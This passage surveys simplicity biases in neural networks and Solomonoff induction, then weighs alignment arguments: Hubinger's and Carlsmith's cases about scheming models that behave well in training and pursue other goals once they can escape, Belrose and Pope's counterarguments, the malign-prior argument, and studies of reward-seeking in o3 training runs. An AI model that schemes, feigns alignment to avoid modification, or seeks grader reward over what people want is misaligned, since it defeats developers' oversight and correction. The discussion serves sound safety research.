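A network with random weights is more likely to compute a function if many settings of the weights produce it. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that functions a much narrower network could also compute account for a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings.

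As a simplified example, suppose a network has 100 hidden units, each with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. Specifying all the weights of one unit takes 44 bits. But if the outgoing weight is zero, the unit has no effect and its incoming weights can take any value, so switching a unit off takes only 4 bits. A function that needs five units therefore has a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, since 5 × 44 + 95 × 4 = 600. Any single setting of all the weights has a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁴⁰⁰.

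This resembles Rathmanner and Hutter's padding argument, in which a short program gains weight because arbitrary bits can follow it. It has the same limitation, because which functions have many settings depends on the architecture and weight distribution the network's designers chose, just as which programs have short codes depends on the universal machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues caution that narrow networks are not the same as short programs, although small networks can directly encode small circuits. A short program can loop for a billion steps, but a circuit has a fixed number of parts, so a preference for small circuits would penalize long calculations that Solomonoff's prior does not. In this respect, the preference is closer to a speed prior. Networks that can reuse their own output and store intermediate results come closer to universal machines, and language models that reason in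 writing are moving in that direction. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs in such systems, and what it implies for practical training methods.

Arthur Jacot has proposed a mechanism based on the size of a network's weights rather than on counting settings. He studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Under certain assumptions, one measure of the weights' overall size is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. A training method that kept this measure small would therefore tend to find functions with small circuits. Ebtekar and colleagues, who summarise the result, say it is not yet clear whether practical training methods do so.

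### The universal prior and the geometry of weights

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects the universal prior M with a measure of simplicity from singular learning theory. This branch of statistics studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

The measure is the learning coefficient, λ. In an ordinary model it is half the number of parameters, and it is smaller when many settings work equally well. For example, a model might say that a coin shows 1 with probability 1/2 + ab, where a and b are parameters between −1/2 and 1/2. If the coin is fair, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, and the learning coefficient is 1/2, compared with 1 for an ordinary model with two parameters.

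A Bayesian who averages over all settings of a model pays for not knowing the best one, and the main part of this cost is λ log n for n observations. After a million flips that is about 20 bits if λ is 1 and about 10 if λ is 1/2, apart from smaller terms. Troiani and Murfet prove that M's total loss on the data obeys a similar bound:

total loss of M ≤ loss of the best setting + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant

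Here m is a whole number that also depends on the geometry of the best settings. The bound holds only if the observations are independent draws from one source and the model meets certain technical conditions.

The proof constructs a single machine that imitates the Bayesian average. The machine uses random input bits to choose a region of the parameter space, then uses more random bits to produce an observation from the parameter setting at the region's centre. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller regions, each inside the last. At step t, the region is small enough that using its centre changes the logarithm of the observation's probability by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the machine's probability for any data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian average. A universal machine can imitate this machine, so dominance gives the bound on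 M.

The result shows that a geometric kind of simplicity matters in Solomonoff's theory, but it doesn't explain the network's success. It shows that the universal prior M does nearly as well as a Bayesian who uses the network as a model. An explanation would need to show that the network does nearly as well as M. The theorem also applies to any suitable computable model, including one built to favour irregular functions, and it concerns an average over all possible weights, not the single set that gradient descent finds.

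### Language models and random programs

Language models predict the next piece of a text, and developers train them by minimizing log loss, the same penalty that appears in Solomonoff's bounds. Because of this parallel, some researchers regard language models as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor.

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tested whether networks can learn to approximate Solomonoff induction. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, the kind behind today's language models, only on the output of random programs run on a universal machine under a time limit. Young reports that transformers did best, but that they did worse on sequences longer than those they had trained on. Citing later work by Tim Genewein and colleagues, he attributes this weakness to how the networks encoded each symbol's position.

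The experiment shows that transformers can learn much of this behaviour from suitable examples, but not that ordinary language models learn it from human text. Because the training sequences alone can't determine predictions on new ones, Ebtekar and colleagues attribute part of the networks' success to inductive biases present before training, and recommend studying those biases directly. More recent work has extended the method. In 2026 Aditya Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network, and Peter Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle.

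*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, by Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei, goes further and argues that ordinary training already approximates the universal prior. In one of its experiments, models improved more after extra training on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. Young interprets the difference as a larger Bayesian update. The result is weak evidence for Solomonoff induction in particular, because almost any learner has more to gain from examples it gets wrong.

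Young also argues that the comparison leaves out training. Solomonoff's predictor continues one sequence, while developers train a language model on a large collection of separate documents. Young therefore compares training to updating his average over universal machines, and using the trained model to predicting with the updated average. As support, he cites a 2024 finding that language models learn better when documents are kept separate than when unrelated ones are run together. The finding fits his account, but unrelated text could hinder any learner.

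### A test of twenty-six models

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison. They argue that minimizing log loss makes a model match the probabilities in its training data, whatever those are, and doesn't by itself make the model weight programs by their length. They accept that a language model may still learn program-like procedures. Like Ebtekar and colleagues, they hold that training data alone can't produce a universal preference.

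They also report measurements on 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. The models had to predict the next digit in sequences from a known class of 177,591 programs. All of them gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class produces.

Zenil and colleagues then compared the models' total log loss with that of a simple counting rule, similar to Laplace's. A mixture that gives this rule a starting weight of 1/10 can lose at most −log₂(1/10), or 3.32 bits, more than the rule does, however long the sequence. None of the models stayed within this limit. After 24 symbols, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits above the counting rule's, the median model's 36.5 bits, and the worst model's 128 bits. Over 256 symbols, the gap for the three best models levelled off between 7 and 13 bits, while other models kept falling further behind.

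The limit of 3.32 bits is too strict as a test of whether a model resembles Solomonoff's predictor. M has to give weight to every computable hypothesis, so the counting rule may start with a weight of less than a tenth. A mixture that gives the rule a starting weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192 would be expected to produce a gap that settles at 7 to 13 bits. The models whose gap kept growing are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, since a mixture's disadvantage has a fixed limit. Even so, a test on 256 symbols can't show that a gap will grow forever.

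The tested models are also small by current standards. Zenil and colleagues exclude frontier systems such as Fable and Astra from their conclusion about purely statistical models because they think these systems combine language models with methods that explicitly construct programs and other models. They consider such systems better, though still limited, candidates for stronger forms of induction.

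### One compressor or a universal prior

Mingard and colleagues describe Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and suggest that results about the optimality of Solomonoff induction might be worth exploring. Discussing their paper at the end of his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts that the match between the networks' prior and a compression method is interesting and perhaps important. But he sees little use, or even meaning, in treating that prior as a proxy for a single universal preference for simplicity. He thinks the match identifies one particular inductive assumption, and that researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

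Other complexity measures gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on Lempel-Ziv compression. But all of these measures are computable, and each detects only certain regularities. The size of the experiment also favours Sterkenburg. Each function is a list of only 128 bits, which is short enough for the choice of universal machine to reverse any ranking by complexity. Until someone chooses a machine, then, a compressor's estimate of the functions' true complexity can't be good or bad.

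The theory of mixtures explains part of the result, but that part does not depend on universality. If a prior gives the target function a probability of 1/1,024, a Bayesian who averages over all functions with that prior loses at most 10 bits while learning all 128 answers, compared with 128 bits under a uniform prior. But every prior has small regret bounds for the functions it favours.

For example, if we permanently reversed the network's answers wherever a table of 128 coin tosses shows heads, the modified network would learn irregular functions that resemble the table as easily as the original learns simple ones. We prefer the original because we expect the problems we meet to resemble "always 0" more than a table of coin tosses, but the bound does not support that expectation.

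Ebtekar and colleagues, writing six months after Sterkenburg, still think that modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. They point to a long trend in which researchers replaced hand-designed visual features with networks that learn their own features, and later with networks that have even less built-in structure. Such systems can also pick up new patterns within a single text, which some researchers compare to Bayesian inference. They suggest that a trained model's weights can serve as part of the background information in their oracle.

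This evidence supports the claim that today's models can learn from a wider range of data than earlier ones did. It doesn't show that they share the guarantees of Solomonoff's predictor, which no computable method has. One can describe any computable method as an approximation of some universal predictor, so "approximate" needs a definition that some models could fail to meet. One could fix a universal machine and a class of programs in advance, then measure how far each model's loss exceeds that of the best program in the class. The study by Zenil and colleagues is a step towards such a test, despite its strict threshold.

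Others have tried to connect the networks' preference to the structure of the world. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues attributed broad generalization to "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models". Mingard and colleagues suggest that, because networks have succeeded on so many scientific problems, their preferences must reflect something deep about nature. These successes are good evidence that many of the problems contain regularities that networks learn easily, and someone who already trusts induction can reasonably expect similar problems to contain them too. But this is again an argument from past success, which can't justify the preference it relies on. Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues what the complexity is low relative to, and why. More examples of successful networks would not answer those questions.

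## Alignment arguments that rely on algorithmic simplicity

AI alignment is the study of how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Some alignment researchers use algorithmic simplicity to argue that training tends to produce models that only pretend to share those goals. Others argue that the universal prior is dangerous, because some short programs may contain agents who want to steer its predictions.

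### Why simple goals might favour deceptive models

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) concerns models that behave well in training only because this helps them reach some other goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls them schemers. For example, a model that wants as many gold coins as possible, forever, might follow instructions during training so that its developers don't change it, then start collecting coins when they can no longer stop it. Until then, it would behave just like a model that really wanted to follow instructions. Both models fit the training data, so which one emerges depends on the training method's inductive assumptions.

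Hubinger's argument from simplicity runs as follows:

1. A model that shares the developers' goal and a model with some other long-term goal can both perform perfectly in training.
2. Both need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their descriptions differ only in the goal.
3. The developers' goal takes many bits to specify, but a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one.
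4. Training favours models with short descriptions.
5. Therefore, training favours deceptive models.

He also considers a model that aims at whatever its developers want, without having their goal written into it. Describing this aim takes fewer bits than describing the full goal, but the description still has to specify whose wishes count and how to interpret them. As the developers' goal gets more complicated, both kinds of honest model need longer descriptions, while the description of the deceptive model's goal can stay the same length.

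Simplicity is only part of his case. He argues that if the outcome of training depends heavily on its early steps, what matters is how much each small change improves performance, and he thinks this favours deception too. He concedes that deceptive models are slower, because they have to work out repeatedly that good behaviour serves their real goal.

Premise 4 is an empirical claim about neural networks. Hubinger supports it partly with the finding by Mingard and others that gradient descent resembles random sampling of weights. He also argues that methods that favour simple algorithms generalize better because "real world data is simplicity-distributed", and calls this a realist approach to Occam's razor. This is the epistemic version of the razor, which Solomonoff's theorems don't establish.

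Even if Occam's razor is true of the world, it may not apply to goals. Carlsmith points out that a preference for simple hypotheses helps a model predict the world if the world is simple, but that unless there are objective moral truths, there is no "true goal" that a simple goal would be more likely to match. If a model acquires a simplicity bias in training because it improves predictions, the bias might also affect the model's goals, but this would need separate evidence.

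### Which code measures a goal

Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity and notes that it depends on the programming language, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine. He suspects that many discussions assume "simplicity realism", the view that all such measures imperfectly track one objective quantity, but he prefers not to assume it.

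He prefers to measure simplicity by the number of weights, or parameters, that a network uses to carry out an algorithm. One practical advantage is that nobody has to choose a universal machine, because the network itself supplies the code. The measure also suggests why training might favour simplicity, since an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other tasks, which could improve performance.

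But the two measures can conflict. As evidence against favouring speed, Hubinger cites translation models that did worst on new text when they had just enough parameters to fit the training data. He treats the smallest network that fits the data as the fastest. If we measured simplicity by parameter count, the same experiment would seem to show that the simplest such network generalizes worst. Carlsmith's measure concerns the parameters used by one part of a network of fixed size, so the experiment doesn't refute him, but it does show that evidence about simplicity on one measure doesn't automatically apply to another.

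Which model looks simpler also depends on whether we describe its goal or its behaviour. A deceptive model's goal is short to describe, but its behaviour follows the pattern "cooperate until there is a chance to seize power, then stop", which resembles "1 until step ten, then 0". The honest model therefore looks simpler when we describe behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a related argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They write that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

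Hubinger could answer that a short program can produce complicated behaviour, so the switch needs no code of its own if the goal and the ability to plan already imply it. This is true of programs that can run for as long as they need. But the experiments on small networks found a bias towards simple lists of outputs, and they don't show whether networks are also biased towards short goals that produce complicated behaviour.

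### How many bits separate the goals

Hubinger says the size of the gap matters a great deal. If the honest model is only 10 bits more complex, a modest change to training might be enough to favour it, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require developers to redesign training completely. He doesn't know which figure is closer.

Carlsmith argues that the gap is probably small. He considers a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters on average. Leaving out the concept of honesty would therefore save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

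Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to want it. The model can then use a pointer, an instruction to pursue a concept it already stores. Carlsmith asks why a pointer to a complicated concept should be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Someone who understands both pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may need no more mental machinery to pursue one than the other.

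Some concepts may be easier for a model to point to than others, as if they came earlier in a numbered database. A schemer could then use whichever long-term goal has the shortest pointer. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument. But a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) can give each one a different 50-bit address. If each bit takes one parameter and the honest goal has a pointer of about average length, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

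Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training uses simplicity. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other tasks, freeing 50 of them makes a negligible difference. But if the probability of a model halves with every extra bit, as in the universal prior, a 50-bit advantage makes one particular model about 10¹⁵ times as probable as another. Carlsmith says Hubinger seems to have such a rule in mind, but Carlsmith doesn't assume it.

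A change of code can easily reverse a gap of this size. Suppose the developers' goal has a 50-bit code and some schemer's goal has a 5-bit code. A new code could use the single bit 0 for the developers' goal and put a 1 in front of the old code for every other goal. The developers' goal would then take 1 bit and the schemer's 6. Under the halving rule, the schemer's goal would go from 2⁴⁵ times as probable as the developers' goal to 1/32 as probable, even though the code for every other goal grew by only one bit.

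This code is artificial, but so is the choice of Python for describing a network's goals. To find the relevant code, we would have to know which goals a particular network can adopt with the smallest changes to its weights. Carlsmith notes that if "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal, the argument seems to predict a hydrogen-maximizing schemer even when training was all about gold coins, which he finds implausible. One could reply that training may shorten the pointers to concepts that matter during training, making them easier to pursue. But the developers' goal and the reward for good performance matter most in training, so this would also help honest models and models that seek only reward.

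Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that this advantage may be very small, and he puts little weight on simplicity arguments by themselves. He thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do is probably a larger disadvantage.

### Counting goals instead of measuring them

The counting argument doesn't have to mention simplicity. Carlsmith's version runs as follows:

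1. Models that perform well without scheming need fairly specific goals, such as getting gold coins in the current task.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme and so to perform well.
3. In this sense, there are more possible schemers that perform well than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The last step needs a probability for each model. The argument works if training is equally likely to select any model that performs well, but Carlsmith doubts that it is. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob will eat. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we don't know which food Bob prefers, we can infer little from the number of restaurants. Training may similarly be biased toward one kind of model.

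A length-weighted prior doesn't supply the missing step either. If training strongly favours short descriptions, a few simple goals have most of the weight, and the number of complicated ones hardly matters. If all goals have equally long descriptions, their number matters, but simplicity gives no reason to expect a schemer. Counting and simplicity are therefore not independent reasons to expect one.

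Belrose and Pope object to the last step by arguing that parallel reasoning wrongly predicts overfitting. In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples give wrong answers to most other problems, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on those problems, but it generalized. They add that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more bad functions.

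Training can also find bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their examples and fail on new cases. These networks often had weights close to those of networks that generalized well, yet ordinary training avoids such bad solutions.

They think both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, since treating all possibilities as equally probable gives different results depending on how we divide them up. They also doubt that a network has a separate goal that training could choose from a list. On their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and a "goal" is our summary of its behavior. If so, the number of imaginable goals is little evidence of what training will produce.

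One reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Counting settings predicts that small networks generalize well, because many more settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one. A defender of the counting argument could therefore count the settings that produce schemers. This is a better approach, but nobody has done it for a large model, and listing imaginable goals is no substitute.

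Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that work. It was reasonable to worry about overfitting before then, and developers may not yet have equally good methods for preventing scheming. Overfitting is also easier to detect, because researchers can test a network on new examples, while a capable schemer would try to pass such tests. The parallel shows that counting functions is a poor guide to what training produces, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers.

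Carlsmith relies on a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we find a strong reason why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Belrose and Pope answer that an equally persuasive hazy argument would have wrongly predicted overfitting. This is a fair reason not to derive a precise probability from the hazy argument, but it can still justify investigating the possibility of scheming, which takes much less evidence than predicting it. Carlsmith estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% for somewhat better-than-human models that pursue goals, understand their situation and undergo standard training. His estimate also draws on arguments about incentives and selection during training.

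He also explains why training might not produce a schemer even if schemer-like goals greatly outnumber the alternatives. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other suitable goal. If each step of training can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps could overcome this ratio, and large training runs may have more than a million. However, these steps help only if schemers differ from other models in a way that affects training. If the two behave identically, as Hubinger assumes, rewards for behaviour alone can't separate them, but a difference in speed or in the use of parameters might.

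### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior is "malign" concerns Solomonoff's ideal predictor, not neural networks. Mark Xu developed it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). In outline, the argument is:

1. The universal prior weights programs by length and ignores how long they run.
2. Some short programs simulate simple universes in which intelligent agents eventually develop.
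3. Some of these agents could work out that people elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and could influence the output of the program that simulates them.
4. They could produce correct predictions until an important decision, and then produce whatever serves their own aims.
5. Such programs together have more weight than the programs that keep predicting correctly.
6. Therefore, the agents would control the prediction when it matters most.

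*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might come to depend on such a prediction. They give the predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask for the next ones. A person in a sealed room will determine those bits after thinking for a year, so people could use the prediction to learn that person's answer in advance. If agents in another universe chose the prediction, they would be choosing the answer that people receive and use as advice.

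Suppose the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits and a program containing such agents has 950. Both fit all the data before the decision, so their weights stay in the ratio of 1 to 2⁵⁰. If we ignore all other programs, M gives the true next bit a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ at the decision. The regret bound allows a loss of 1,000 bits, so it permits this loss of about 50. Afterwards, the correct program dominates M's predictions, but this may be too late for people who acted on the false one.

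Premise 5 of the argument needs a measure of simplicity. Using Leike and Hutter's method of mixing priors, we can build a universal machine for which this premise is false by giving half the weight to a deterministic true source. We can also build one for which the argument's conclusion is true by giving nearly all the weight to one agent-controlled program. Whether the universal prior is malign therefore depends on the choice of machine.

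Defenders of the argument presumably have natural machines in mind. But nobody has counted the bits needed to specify a suitable universe, its agents and the place where their output appears, or compared the total with the bits needed to specify our own universe and the sensor. A 50-bit lead, as in the example, would be smaller than the few hundred bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ. A gap of many thousands of bits would make the argument more robust, but establishing that gap would also require a calculation.

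A speed prior also penalizes programs for running time. If a universe takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps to produce the agents' output, the penalty is 400 bits, which could eliminate the agents' advantage. But if the correct program simulates our own universe just as slowly, both programs would receive a similar penalty, and a faster approximation might have more weight than either.

The debate has continued on the forum LessWrong, whose page *Malign Prior Arguments* collects several versions and replies. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as if it were outside the world it predicts, although any real predictor would run on a computer inside that world. Wyeth thinks this mistake could let outside agents influence the predictions, but he still has many reservations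 about whether the argument works. A commenter on his post expects the argument to fail once someone tries to state it formally, and adds that it may not apply to the approximations that any real machine would have to use.

The agents also have to approximate M, because they live inside a computer program and can't calculate it exactly. M includes programs like theirs, whose agents make approximations of their own. It isn't clear that the agents could approximate M well enough to know when and how to interfere. But they may not need an exact answer if they can recognize important decisions in some other way.

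Carlsmith mentions the malign-prior argument in connection with scheming, because an unlimited search for the shortest program might select one that contains agents with their own plans. He doubts that such arguments should count for much in predicting what training will do. Gradient descent adjusts one network with a fixed number of parameters, and doesn't search through every program that could have produced the data. The malign-prior argument is a reason not to trust an ideal Solomonoff predictor with important decisions, but at most an indirect reason to expect trained networks to scheme.

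### Measuring what training rewards

Researchers can also study which goals training favours without a universal prior, by observing models while they learn. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes models care more about the grader than about what people want.

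Telling a model what the grader likes wouldn't be enough to show whether it seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns the grader prefers a compact way of writing loops, and then starts using it. The model may want a higher score, or it may have inferred that users prefer this style too. The researchers therefore gave models conflicting beliefs by training them on invented documents, some about what the grader rewards and others about what users or developers want. A model should follow the grader if it seeks reward, but not if it follows people's intentions.

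They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Apollo Research, the safety lab that ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The comparison covers only one run and assumes that every version absorbed the two beliefs about equally well. It also measures reward-seeking, which differs from scheming because a model may seek a high score without a long-term plan. But the result comes from actual models at successive stages of training, and it would stay the same if we described their goals in another programming language.

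A simple calculation shows how training can spread a trait. Suppose 1% of a model's answers show some trait, and training gives those answers twice as much weight as the others. In 1970 George Price published an equation for this kind of change in biology. Leaving out changes that arise in other ways, it states that

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with success / average success

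Here the covariance is 0.0099 and the average success is 1.01, so the share rises by about 0.0098, to nearly 2%. After ten steps it is about 91%. A trait that starts in one answer in a million needs about 20 steps to reach 50%.

This resembles the way Bayes' rule updates a mixture, but the starting shares are now frequencies that researchers can try to measure in a particular model instead of deriving them from program lengths. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation to track traits that spread even though the reward doesn't target them. In real networks, strengthening one answer also alters others, so a full account has to include these side effects, which the simple calculation leaves out.

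Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for separating and measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and reports tests of it on several training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Only programming tasks reinforce a habit that helps only with programming, while every task can reinforce trying to please the grader.

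*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In this model, reward-seeking can start with a very low probability and still dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. The starting probability still matters, but more variety can compensate for a lower one, and experiments could test this tradeoff.

This also gives people who treat simplicity as weak evidence a better reason to do so. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes that schemers and reward-seeking models are both simple in the sense that a single goal guides them in every context. It suggests that training may favour such goals because it reinforces widely useful patterns of thought more often. On this explanation, "simple" means useful across many tasks, and researchers can test the claim by varying the tasks.

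The same post gives a reason to expect reward-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to decide that seeking reward serves its long-term goal, and to check whether another strategy would serve it better. If training never uses the ability to choose another strategy, that ability might be lost. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this reasoning more burdensome by putting models under more time pressure, or by making real chances to escape harder to distinguish from traps.
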